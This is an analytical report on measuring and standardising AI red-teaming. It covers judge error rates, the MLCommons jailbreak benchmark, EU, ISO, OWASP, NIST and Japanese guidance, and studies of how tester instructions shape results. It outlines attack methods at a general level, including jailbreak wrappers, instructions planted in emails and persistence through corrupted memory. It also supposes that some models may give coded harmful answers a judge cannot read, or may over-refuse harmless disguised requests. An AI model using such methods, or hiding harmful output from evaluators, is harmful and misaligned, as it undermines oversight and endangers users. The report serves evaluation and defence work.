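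Some of this is repairable. If people label a sample of replies from each system by hand, they can work out TPR and FPR for that system and turn the formula round:

α = (attack success rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Each system and each type of attack needs its own labels, because an attack that produces gibberish can fool a judge in ways that other attacks don't. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers rarely check, let alone report, how their judge performed on each model.

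### AILuminate in October 2026

The most ambitious attempt at a shared measure comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that publishes AI benchmarks under the name AILuminate. Version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark covered 39 models, and MLCommons reported that all of them did worse under attack than in the ordinary safety test. It removed the models' names from the results and warned that the judge scoring the responses made too many errors for high-stakes decisions.

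Version 1.0 names the systems. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe sending 264 harmful requests to eight models, 24 requests for each of 11 kinds of harm. Each request goes in twice, once as it stands and once wrapped in a known jailbreak, and the same judge scores both replies. The difference is the "resilience gap":

resilience gap = unsafe replies under attack − unsafe replies without attack

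Across all eight models, the unsafe share was 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Pairing the two tests is sensible because both use the same requests and the same judge. It also exposes weaknesses that a plain safety test would miss. For violent crime, the unsafe share was under 2% for plain requests and nearly 17% under attack.

Maple and colleagues also have a good argument for a common definition of success. They couldn't always reproduce the published success rates of the attacks they borrowed. One reason was that some studies count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, others count only a real attempt at an answer, and others count only a reply that gives the attacker what they asked for.

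The benchmark leaves out many of the products the hospital might buy. All eight models it tests are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. MLCommons excluded closed models partly because their terms of service may forbid adversarial testing.

The judge is a bigger problem. Maple and colleagues compared it with 859 replies that people had labelled, and found that it missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. At those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of replies on the benchmark, even if every model had behaved perfectly. It flagged 18.65% under attack. Correcting that figure for the judge's errors gives a true rate of about −42%, which is impossible. So the judge must have made fewer false alarms on the benchmark than on the labelled sample, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to score. Nobody outside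 MLCommons can say how many fewer, and readers can't correct the benchmark's numbers until somebody labels replies from the benchmark run.

Maple and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say the absolute rates aren't precise, and they rely on grades that compare each system with a reference system, so that errors common to both should cancel. A system gets a "good" if its unsafe rate is between half and one and a half times the reference's. But the errors cancel only if the judge makes similar errors on both systems, and Maple and colleagues accept that it may not. They are also withholding each system's results for individual harms until they can attach margins of error, which is more restraint than most publishers of leaderboards show.

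Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. They may be robust, or they may have failed to interpret the disguised requests or given harmful answers in a coded form that the judge couldn't read. They may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, in which case they might refuse a harmless question disguised the same way. The published data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, though sending harmless requests in the same disguises would be an easy way to test the last one.

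Even MLCommons can't compare its benchmark's results across versions. The average gap for text models was 19.8 points in version 0.5 and later fell to 7.57, but Maple and colleagues warn readers not to take the fall as progress, since the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. Examination boards deal with this problem by repeating some old questions in each new exam. MLCommons could likewise run part of the old test beside the new one for a year, though developers would have had time to prepare for the reused attacks.

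### The objection that comparable means frozen

AILuminate uses only known attack techniques, and its attacker sends one message without seeing the response or revising the attack. Even if the judge and the prompts were fixed, critics could still say that the benchmark compares the wrong quantity. In Chouldechova's terms, it estimates α for an attacker who never learns, and adaptive attacks on published defences showed that this is a poor guide to how a real attacker would perform. The ranking can be wrong as well as the estimates themselves, since the fixed template in Nasr and colleagues' tests hid clear differences between the defences on GPT-5 Mini.

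MLCommons keeps its attacks secret so that developers can't train on them, but the attacks are still fixed.

The best reply is that comparison doesn't require identical attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that repeating a procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. An unchanged benchmark stops measuring the same thing once a developer has trained on its questions. Measuring toxic speech in Canada requires one definition but different procedures for English and French. A standard could therefore fix the goal, the attacker's access, the budget and the judge, and leave the method open.

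The hospital could do this on a small scale by planting an invented patient with an invented appointment in both chatbots' records and asking each team to extract the appointment. Each team gets an ordinary patient's login, 40 hours and 2,000 messages, and may do whatever it likes within those limits. Because the appointment is invented, a team can't guess its details, and the judge only has to check whether they appear in the transcript, which removes most of the trouble with judges. This method works for goals with a definite end state, like stealing a record or sending an email, but much less well for goals like "produce hate speech".

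Results can also be compared by cost. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and ranked them by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Using cost removes the confusion over tries, because each try costs money. If a try costs 5 cents and works 1% of the time, a success costs $5 on average, and the vendor who reports 1% and the competitor who reports 63% would have to agree on that figure. Maple and colleagues complain that the leaderboard leaves out hazards such as hate and self-harm, which matter more to the hospital than nerve agents do.

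### What unequal attackers do to the numbers

Leaving the method free has a price, because the result then depends on who is attacking. Suppose two teams attack two chatbots under the same rules, and that these are the shares of goals each team would reach:

| | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Team 2 | 30% | 15% |

Both teams find Y harder to break. But if the maker of Y hires Team 1 and the maker of X hires Team 2, the published results are 40% for Y and 30% for X, and the hospital buys X, the weaker product. This happens even though the rules are identical and the judge makes no errors. The maker of Y also learns that hiring the better team lost it a sale.

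The obvious solution is for both teams to attack both chatbots. One team should start with X and the other with Y, because whatever they learn on the first will help them on the second. This doubles the cost, and it requires two competitors to give the same people access to their products in the same few weeks, before either releases a new version. A regulator could insist on that, but a hospital probably couldn't.

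Two teams may also disagree about which chatbot is weaker if, for example, one team is good at inventing stories and the other at exploiting software. Which chatbot is safer then depends on which kind of attacker the hospital expects.

The best result any team achieved is a reasonable measure of a single system's danger, since a real attacker might be as good as the best tester. It is less suitable for comparing systems, because each extra team, like each extra message, is another chance to find a worse failure. A developer that lets ten teams attack its product will tend to report a worse result than a competitor that lets in two. The standard would therefore also have to fix the number of teams, or require every team's result to be published.

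A cheaper adjustment is to have every team attack the same practice system first. If Team 1 reaches 50% of the goals there and Team 2 reaches 25%, the hospital has some warning that a 40% from one and a 30% from the other can't be compared at face value. The practice system would need regular replacement, like an accreditation board's exam targets, and it measures only a team's skill at attacking that system. A team that did badly on it might still be the first to notice something odd about chatbot Y.

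## What the rules and standards for AI red-teaming prescribe

The official texts on AI red-teaming deal mostly with how to organise a test and what to write down afterwards. Few specify what testers should try. The EU's AI Act, which has the most legal weight, covers the subject in a single sentence.

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate such a model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and the evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model".

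The Act's grammar suggests that adversarial testing is part of the evaluation and so must also follow a standardised protocol. On a looser reading, the developer needs standardised protocols for the evaluation as a whole but may attack the model however it likes. The difference matters little in practice for now because the Act names no protocol. The state-of-the-art requirement also limits how weak a protocol can be. Nasr and colleagues broke most of twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, so a developer would have trouble claiming that replaying a list of old jailbreaks is the state of the art.

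One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, allows either internal or independent outside testing. An annex requires the developer to describe its adversarial testing in the model's technical documentation.

The detailed provisions are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Most of the large Western developers signed, but xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to red-teaming, and Meta refused to sign.

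The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A developer assessing whether its new model would help an amateur make a pathogen, for example, can choose its methods, and the Code mentions question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and trials that measure how much the model helps people. But the evaluations must include "open-ended testing of the model", partly to find "unexpected behaviours". This clearly protects the tester's freedom, since a developer that ran only a fixed list of tests would break its commitment.

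The Code also regulates how hard testers must try. Their efforts to draw out the model's abilities must match what realistic misusers could manage, and the safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. These requirements don't specify a number of prompts or hours. The developer decides who the realistic misuser is, so a developer that assumes misusers will make little effort can stop testing early.

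The Code is more specific about testers. It gives examples of suitable qualifications, such as a PhD or three years of relevant experience, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal while few people are qualified to test models for pathogen-related risks.

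Signatories also promise to give independent evaluators free research access to released models and not to subject them to "legal or technical retaliation" for their work. In turn, the evaluators must not disrupt the service or misuse users' data, and must follow the developer's disclosure policy. This helps outside testers, who otherwise risk losing their accounts for doing what the developer's terms of service forbid.

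The Code also asks for reproducible evaluations, which can be compatible with open-ended testing. A tester who finds a new jailbreak can save the prompts, settings and model version so that someone else can rerun the attack, ideally many times because the model's answers vary. Reproducing the finding doesn't require repeating the search that led to it.

Developers have to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let the office see what the judge counted as harmful. But if the judge is wrong about one reply in five, a set of five samples will contain no errors about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 33%). The office can ask for more samples, and probably should.

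### ISO's two drafts

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is the obvious place to look for the Act's "standardised protocols". It is preparing a series of standards on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, with the IEC, its sister body for electrical standards.

Part 7, which ISO registered as a project on 15 April 2025, is about red-teaming. Its published scope describes "technology-agnostic guidance" for all types of AI system. It will cover definitions, the identification of risks and attack vectors, methods for planning and carrying out assessments, and procedures for documenting findings. In late August 2026 ISO still listed part 7 as an approved work item, meaning the committee has taken on the project but national bodies have no committee draft to comment on. Any claim about its effect on testers is therefore a guess based on the scope.

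Under that scope, the methods will follow the processes of ISO/IEC 29119, a series of general software-testing standards, "as appropriate". The series covers planning, designing, running and reporting on tests, and some testers who value improvisation have opposed it. In 2014 the International Society for Software Testing, a group of professional testers, petitioned ISO to withdraw the first parts. The group argued that the profession had never agreed on them, and many feared that testers would end up writing documents instead of looking for bugs.

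29119 allows improvising, though the fear that it wouldn't was understandable. It defines exploratory testing as a practice in which the tester "spontaneously designs and executes tests" using what she has learned so far, which is a fair description of what a good red-teamer does. If part 7 builds on this definition, red-teaming can stay open-ended. If it builds mainly on the parts about test cases specified in advance, the result will be closer to a benchmark. An earlier volume, part 2, already applies 29119 to AI in general. According to ISO (2025), it bases the choice of test practices on a system's risks, which at least doesn't push everyone towards the same test.

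Part 8 is narrower. It will cover both benchmarking and red-teaming, but only for generative AI that takes text and returns text, such as a chatbot or a summariser. Singapore proposed it, and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) presents it as a way to improve "the reproducibility and comparability of results". According to ISO, a working group had prepared a draft by June 2026.

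The proposal is more cautious than the press release. In it, ISO describes red-teaming as "an adversarial and dynamic process" that draws on the ingenuity of people and models, and contrasts it with benchmarking. The standard is meant to be "qualitative" and to avoid technical quantities such as a "minimum number of prompts".

Leaving the number of tries open lets testers spend their time where the system looks weak. But it makes results harder to compare, since two vendors could presumably both comply while trying each request a very different number of times. The drafters could solve most of this problem without prescribing a number by requiring every tester to report how many times they tried each request.

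The proposal confines red-teaming to "prompt-based attacks". This leaves out techniques such as data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts a model's training data, and model inversion, in which the attacker works backwards from the model's answers to that data. The stated reason is that governments and companies mostly red-team with prompts today. This doesn't quite justify the choice, because attackers don't have to follow current testing practice. A text-only standard would also exclude instructions written across an image, as in Microsoft's tests. Part 7 could fill these gaps, since it is supposed to apply to every kind of AI system.

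### OWASP's manual

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write widely used guides to software security. In *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, OWASP states that it wants a "standardized methodology for AI Red Teaming". The resulting *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, published on 20 October 2026, covers models, applications and AI agents in eight phases.

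NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases when the draft was open for public comment in July. Applied to the email assistant that a scammer hopes to hijack, they would go roughly like this:

1. In planning and scoping, the team agrees its objectives and rules of engagement with the vendor and assembles people with the right mix of skills.
2. In reconnaissance, the testers study the assistant from outside. They might work out which family of models it runs on from the way it refuses unsafe requests.
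3. In surface mapping, they chart every point where someone could influence the assistant, including incoming email, and compare this map with lists of known threats.
4. In exploitation, they attack, for example by planting instructions in an email.
5. In persistence and escalation, they check whether the attack survives the end of the conversation, perhaps by corrupting the assistant's memory, and whether it can push the assistant into actions it should not be able to take.
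6. In impact assessment, they work out what data leaked and how far the damage could spread.
7. In evaluation and reporting, they score the results and write them up for executives, engineers and compliance staff.
8. In remediation, the vendor repairs the weaknesses, and each successful attack becomes an automatic check on later versions of the product.

This procedure for thinking about a target fixes the order of the work much more tightly than its content. The third phase may be the most useful for preserving adversarial value, because testers who draw the map themselves will probably notice paths specific to this assistant. The lists of known threats work against this, because a hurried team could copy its attacks from them and not use the map.

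Fixed attack sets are useful in the last phase. Once testers have found an attack, replaying it is the right way for the vendor to check whether the next update makes the system vulnerable to it again.

The draft's metrics included the attack success rate, the false-positive rate and pass@k, which in AI research usually means the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Teams could prevent much of the confusion about how many attempts a success rate reflects by publishing both their single-attempt rate and their pass@k. The manual is guidance, so they don't have to publish either.

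NeuralTrust has a stake in the manual, since it sells AI security products and the appendix features a jailbreak it invented. Its account is still more informative about what happens in each phase, and the manual's final version has the same eight phases.

OWASP also advises buyers of red-teaming. According to the summary in Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026), major warning signs include stock jailbreak libraries passed off as original work and promises of "one-click testing" or complete coverage. Good signs include custom tests that produce new findings, multi-turn evaluations that others can reproduce, and human checks of serious results. A vendor who examines an AI agent's text but not its tool calls misses the most important risks.

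A vendor could therefore meet a standard limited to text prompts and still look weak by OWASP's criteria. OWASP also sensibly leaves the choice of attacks to the vendor while giving the customer a reason to refuse a vendor who tries only familiar ones.

### NIST and Japan

NIST's main advice on the subject is in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a long list of optional actions for organisations. It recommends red-teaming against attacks including prompt injection, data poisoning and model extraction, a broader range than ISO plans for part 8. It also recommends red-teaming or similar exercises to find "anomalous or unforeseen failure modes". A fixed attack set could hardly find these, because it covers only failures that someone has already foreseen.

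NIST writes that the quality of red-teaming results "is related to the background and expertise of the AI red team itself". Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming software, quotes this passage in its own advice on choosing a team. NIST distinguishes teams made up of members of the public, experts, a mixture of the two, or people working with AI. It recommends that teams be diverse and know the field in which the system will operate, so a team testing a hospital's chatbot would include nurses as well as hackers. It does not require testers to pass an examination or have a minimum amount of experience.

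NIST also advises organisations to analyse red-team results further before basing decisions on them. That seems right for open-ended tests, where a low success rate may only mean that the testers ran out of ideas.

Japan's government-backed AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) published a guide to red-teaming methodology in 2024 and later revised it. The guide divides the work into 15 steps, from forming the team to following up on repairs, and describes the attack in more detail than NIST does. Testers write risk scenarios, which describe what could go wrong, and turn them into attack scenarios, which describe how an attacker would cause it. They then try individual prompts, develop what the guide calls attack signatures and procedures, and attack the entire system around the model. The guide covers automated tools and manual testing separately.

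The order of these steps is useful because it builds a little adaptation into the procedure. A tester sends simple prompts first, sees what the model lets through, and uses that knowledge to develop the larger attack. However, the sequence doesn't guarantee that she will keep revising an attack that fails. A team could also carry out each step once, badly, and still have complete paperwork.

### What the texts leave open

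In the table, "requires" marks what a developer bound by the text must do, and "recommends" marks advice. The two ISO rows describe what the drafters have announced. The AI Act binds developers by law, and the Code binds those that have signed it.

| Text | Process | Scope and threat model | Testers | Attacks | Scoring | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(a) | Requires standardised protocols, names none | Fixes the aim of finding systemic risks | Open | Requires adversarial testing, leaves methods open | Open | Requires documentation |
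| EU Code of Practice | Requires rigorous, reproducible evaluation | Fixes four risks, leaves the choice of attacker to the developer | Requires outsiders, with exceptions; suggests qualifications | Requires open-ended testing, leaves methods open | Developers set their own thresholds | Fixes minimum contents, including samples |
| ISO part 7 (in preparation) | Plans guidance based on software-testing standards | Plans guidance on finding risks and attack vectors | Not in the announced scope | Plans guidance on methods | Not in the announced scope | Plans procedures |
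| ISO part 8 (in preparation) | Plans requirements and guidance | Limits the systems to text in, text out | Not in the announced scope | Limits them to prompts, sets no minimum number | Plans methods for interpreting results | Plans good practice for documentation |
| OWASP manual | Recommends eight phases | Recommends mapping the system; the team sets its objectives | Recommends a mix of skills | Recommends families of attack | Recommends common metrics | Recommends reports for three audiences |
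| NIST profile | Recommends red-teaming, prescribes no sequence | Recommends types of attack to consider | Recommends diversity and expertise | Open within those types | Open | Recommends further analysis before use |
| Japan AISI guide | Recommends 15 steps | Recommends written risk and attack scenarios | Recommends a mix of attackers and subject experts | Recommends an order, leaves content open | Open | Recommends a report and follow-up |

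None of the texts in the table prescribes a list of prompts as the attacks to run, which is reassuring for anyone who fears that standards will replace red teams with such a list. The Code of Practice comes close to ruling out tests that consist only of one. The main restriction is in ISO part 8, which limits the kinds of attack that will count as red-teaming.

The texts in the table prescribe little about scoring. OWASP names metrics, but none of the texts names a common judge or sets a maximum rate of judging errors. The hospital therefore couldn't tell whether the chatbot with 2% was safer than the one with 9%, even if both vendors followed every text. MLCommons has done more on scoring than any of the rule-makers.

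The threat-model requirements are also weaker than the column suggests. The Code requires testers to match realistic misusers and Japan's guide calls for written scenarios, but the developer writes them. None of the texts requires a counterpart to the central bank's test manager, who can reject a scope that leaves out the difficult parts.

### Outside auditors in the United States

American politicians have focused more on auditors than on red teams. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits, and California will register AI auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It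 is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

None of these three commitments in the accord requires adversarial testing. An auditor may commission an attack, or may find that a company's controls already include one. But a duty to hire an auditor, whether in Illinois or in Washington, doesn't by itself oblige anyone to attack a model.

Auditors usually compare what a company did with what it was supposed to do. If a developer's safety plan calls for running 500 known jailbreaks against its model every quarter, the auditor checks that the developer ran them on time and recorded the results accurately. The developer can pass this audit without anyone trying a new attack on the model. The auditor could just as easily check a commitment to a month of unscripted attacks by outsiders. An audit requirement therefore strengthens whatever red-teaming provisions the plan or the law contains, and adds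 little where there are none.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

ISO can't make anyone follow its standards, but governments can. ISO anticipates this on the cover of a draft in its AI-testing series, which asks reviewers to bear in mind that drafts may become "standards to which reference may be made in national regulations" (ISO, 2025).

The simplest way to make a standard binding is to write its contents into law. Australia did this for internet-connected consumer devices. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) reports that since 4 March 2026, manufacturers and suppliers there have had to follow rules based on a voluntary security standard from ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI has also published a security standard for AI systems, which a government could write into law in the same way.

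The EU usually does this more indirectly. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard that covers certain duties in a law. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*. The standard is then "harmonised", and a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume the company has met the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies may use another method, but then they have to prove that it is good enough.

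No harmonised standard exists yet for Article 55, so developers may rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance until one appears. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that haven't signed must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. The Commission can fine developers that break their duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

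CEN's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, went out for public enquiry in May 2026. Its listing connects it to the AI Act but marks it "Not Harmonized". A company that followed the draft today might well improve its security, but it would not gain a presumption of conformity with the Act.

ISO's part 7 will be a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or agreement is incomplete. It cannot be harmonised in that form, because only a full European standard can be. Even before any harmonisation, part 7 could have legal effects, because developers and regulators looking for a "standardised protocol" would naturally turn to the international document with red-teaming in its title. A developer that ignored it might have to explain why.

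California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, takes a lighter approach. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards. They don't have to adopt any particular standard, but they can be penalized for giving a false account of what they do. Private buyers can impose stricter requirements by contract. For example, if a hospital's contract required a chatbot vendor to follow the OWASP manual, skipping one of the manual's phases would be a breach.

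Legal force can change a standard's effect even if the wording stays the same. As advice, a list of attack types is a useful reminder, and a conscientious team will go beyond it. Once the list carries a presumption of conformity, a developer that has worked through it is legally safe and has less reason to continue, since further testing costs money and may reveal problems it then has to fix. Drafters can counter this by requiring open-ended testing, as the Code of Practice does, so that a developer earns the presumption only if its testers worked through the list and also spent time testing beyond it. They would probably have to specify how much time, and so far the Code's 20 business days is the closest any of these texts comes to a figure.

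## What is lost when testers or defenders know the test in advance

Once a red-teaming standard is public, testers and developers can both read it, and either can weaken the test. Suppose a standard names ten kinds of prompt injection that anyone testing an email assistant has to try. The testers may try only those ten, although an eleventh would have worked. This narrowing can happen even if the assistant's developer has never seen the list. The developer may also build a filter for those ten kinds and fix nothing else. This preparation spoils the result however skilful the testers are, as long as they keep to the list.

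Keeping the test list secret from the vendor prevents preparation, but it doesn't stop testers from narrowing their search to what's on the list. Giving the testers a week to work without the list helps with both problems, because they have to find their own attacks and the vendor can't prepare for attacks nobody has thought of yet.

### How the brief changes the result

Feffer and colleagues' 2026 study of red-teaming instructions covered 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods. The instructions varied along 13 dimensions, including their length, how precisely they named the risk, and whether they gave examples or defined harm. One brief asked for little more than getting the AI to behave badly, while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each. Two exercises that look for the same harm in the same system may therefore start from very different instructions.

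Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment that varied only the instructions. They took five real briefs for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and KAIST, a South Korean university. A language model rewrote each brief for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of precision, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, the vaguest version specified only "physical harm", the middle one specified loss of life, and the most precise one specified step-by-step instructions for making ricin, a poison.

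An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version, and a program called PAIR refined them for use against five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model scored each reply out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Explicit definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
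| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Precision in naming the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

Examples probably help because they give the attacker a pattern to imitate. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition may lead to prompts that trigger the target's refusals.

The averages for precision hide large differences between types of harm. For physical harm, 13.9% of attacks from the vaguest briefs succeeded against the most heavily guarded target, compared with only about 5% of those from the two more precise versions. For harm to autonomy, the success rate fell steadily as the brief became more precise. For psychological harm, the most precise brief had the highest success rate, at 22.7%.

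The kind of harm affected the success rate almost as much as the choice of target model. Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the harm multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplies them by about 1.31. From a success rate of 17%, close to the experiment's average, a change of harm would raise the rate to about 20% and a change of model to about 21%. A hospital comparing two chatbots could mistake a difference in the harms tested for a difference between the chatbots.

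But this partly reflects what the testers were looking for, not how the brief was worded. If models are better guarded against poison recipes than against cruel remarks, a brief about poison will give a lower rate however well it is written. The choice among the five original briefs changed the odds only about 1.16-fold, although that estimate leaves out whatever the examples and definitions already explain.

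None of these figures measures narrowing directly. A success rate measures how often attacks work, and the successful attacks could all use the same trick. Examples may even raise the rate by encouraging the attacker to repeat itself. If so, a developer that wants to discover new kinds of attack might do better with the lower-scoring brief.

The attackers were also language models, and people may react differently to a brief. A single model judged every reply. The examples and definitions came with their original briefs rather than being assigned at random, so the comparison is between a few of the five briefs and the rest. Those briefs also differ in other ways, which even 20,000 attempts can't correct for. The result for definitions is only just statistically significant. However, the pattern held when Feffer and colleagues used a stronger commercial model, first as the attacker and then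 as the target.

They want every red-team report to include its instructions, or to describe them along the 13 dimensions if the text would help criminals. This rule seems easy to add to the reporting element of a standard, since it leaves testers free to attack however they like.

### Checklists at work

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. One worked at a social media company whose AI wrote comments under users' posts. His four-person team divided up a list of keywords and never discussed anything beyond it. Another wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms. A tester in either job could cover the whole list without finding a harm that its compilers hadn't already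 thought of.

Ren and colleagues argue that lists of risks can turn from flexible guides into "rigid scripts". Defence teams see the list early and strengthen the system against what is on it, so attacks from the list become less effective. Managers then press the red team for new attacks. One manager told testers to use their imagination, because engineers would already have defended against any strategy documented online.

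That manager was too optimistic. AgentDojo's public attack template still succeeded 30% of the time against an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Pro in Nasr and colleagues' tests. A team that skips known attacks can miss the ones most criminals would try first.

The evidence for the rigid scripts is thin. The interviewee Ren and colleagues cite described a demand for novelty, which is nearly the opposite of a script. Elsewhere they recommend lists of risks to help testers compare strategies and notice blind spots. Their interviewees were 26 years old on average, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

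Another interviewee's account suggests that testers can narrow their search even without a written standard. He said that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for flaws in the training, fall into the defenders' trap and become less creative. Removing the standard wouldn't help them, but hiring outsiders might.

Some companies would treat any list as the most they have to do. An engineer at an e-commerce firm said the firm didn't want to be the least compliant company on AI safety, so "we'll aim to be the second least".

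### Instructions that spread testers out

Instructions can also widen a search, because testers left alone tend to drift towards attacks they know or harms that are easy to elicit. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) used a program to write a different brief for every conversation. Each brief gave the tester a safety rule to make the model break, a level of aggression and a setting such as information search or entertainment. If the rule was about hate speech or stereotypes, the brief also named a demographic group to target. The tester chose the topic and how to carry out the attack. In January 2024, 225 testers produced 8,360 conversations this way.

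Weidinger and colleagues compared a sample of these conversations with samples from two earlier exercises, one by Anthropic and one at the DEF CON hacker conference. They mapped all the conversations by similarity of content and divided the map into 20 clusters. From looking at the map, they concluded that their method covered the range of content well and that its conversations were less bunched together than the others, even though its instructions were more specific.

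STAR's own counts don't really show this. About 42% of its conversations fell into two clusters, one on gender and race bias and the other on racism. The two largest clusters held 37% of Anthropic's conversations and 30% of DEF CON's. STAR's concentration is unsurprising, because its designers deliberately emphasised hate speech and stereotypes. Directing testers this way is useful if the designers chose well.

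The map also included conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a system behaved badly. About 44% of these were in two clusters, one on advice and recommendations and the other on software and image analysis, compared with only about 1% of the STAR conversations. This gap shows how far a sensible list of risks can lead testers away from the complaints of real users. It isn't a failure of the method, since many of the flagged conversations may have been about poor answers and not about safety. To find out whether the instructions widened the search, Weidinger and colleagues would have needed a second group of testers attacking the same model without the instructions.

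### Software testers with and without a script

Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2007) ran that kind of comparison on ordinary software in *Defect Detection Efficiency*. They had 79 software-engineering students test an open-source program that contained both real and planted defects. Each student used test cases written in advance for one 90-minute session and explored freely in another. The students found about as many defects either way.

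Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, repeated the experiment and again found no difference in the number of defects, though the scripted testers reported more defects that didn't exist. But *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014) reports four experiments with 24 practitioners and 46 students, in which the people who explored freely found significantly more defects.

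Some of the disagreement might arise because testers who write test cases during the session have less time to test. Itkonen and Mäntylä suspect that time pressure hurts scripted testing more. They also found that scripts make testing easier to manage in a large organisation, and that people who explored freely had trouble recording what they had done, which matters to a regulator who wants to reproduce a finding.

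The experiments also treat scripting as all or nothing. A practitioner's article on DevelopSense, also titled *Defect Detection Efficiency*, criticizes the paper *Defect Detection Efficiency* for treating exploration as just another technique. *Exploratory Testing* (2017) asked experienced testers at four Swedish companies to rewrite an existing test case at several levels between free exploration and a full script. Most red-teaming standards fall somewhere in that range, including OWASP's eight phases, which neither the scripted nor the exploratory testing in the experiments closely resembles.

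These experiments provide evidence about narrowing but not about preparation, because the programs' defects did not change in response to the testers. Scripted testers did not find more defects in any of the experiments, so prescribing test cases in a standard should not be expected to improve discovery. The case for prescribing them has to rest on comparison and record-keeping.

### When to announce what will be tested

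Preparation isn't always bad, since a vendor that fixes ten weaknesses to pass a test has still fixed them. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) used speeding as a comparison to examine when it is better to tell people what a test will cover. If the police announce where they are, drivers slow down only there. If the police hide, drivers slow down everywhere or not at all, depending on how much they want to speed and how likely a fine is.

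The same reasoning applies to AI developers. In a simplified version, there are N kinds of attack, and a test covers T of them. Closing each weakness costs the developer c, and each weakness the test finds costs it L, in fines or lost sales. The developer cares only about money. Then:

- Secret test: the developer closes every weakness if c < L × T/N, and otherwise closes none.
- Announced test: the developer closes the T tested weaknesses if c < L, and ignores the rest.

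With 100 kinds of attack, a test that covers ten of them, and a loss of £50,000 for each weakness found, the number of weaknesses the developer closes is:

| Cost of closing each weakness | Secret test | Announced test |
|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | 100 | 10 |
| £20,000 | 0 | 10 |
| £60,000 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a test covers ten of 100 possible flaws. A developer that can fix flaws easily will fix all 100 if it doesn't know which ten will be tested, but only those ten if it does. A developer that finds repairs difficult will fix nothing and hope to pass a secret test, so announcing the ten flaws at least gets those fixed. Lazear reaches the same conclusion about schools, where weaker students need to know exactly what is on the exam and able students learn more under a vaguer standard. A regulator following his advice might tell a start-up what it will test but not tell the largest AI developers.

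This reasoning doesn't fully apply to security. A student who learns ten facts out of 100 knows more than one who learned nothing, and nobody goes looking for the other 90, but an attacker will look for the weaknesses that haven't been fixed. Fixing ten weaknesses will stop a scammer who copies old attacks from the internet, if those ten include the common ones, but someone willing to spend a week will probably find an eleventh. Announcing the test is therefore less useful in security than in education, unless most attackers make little effort.

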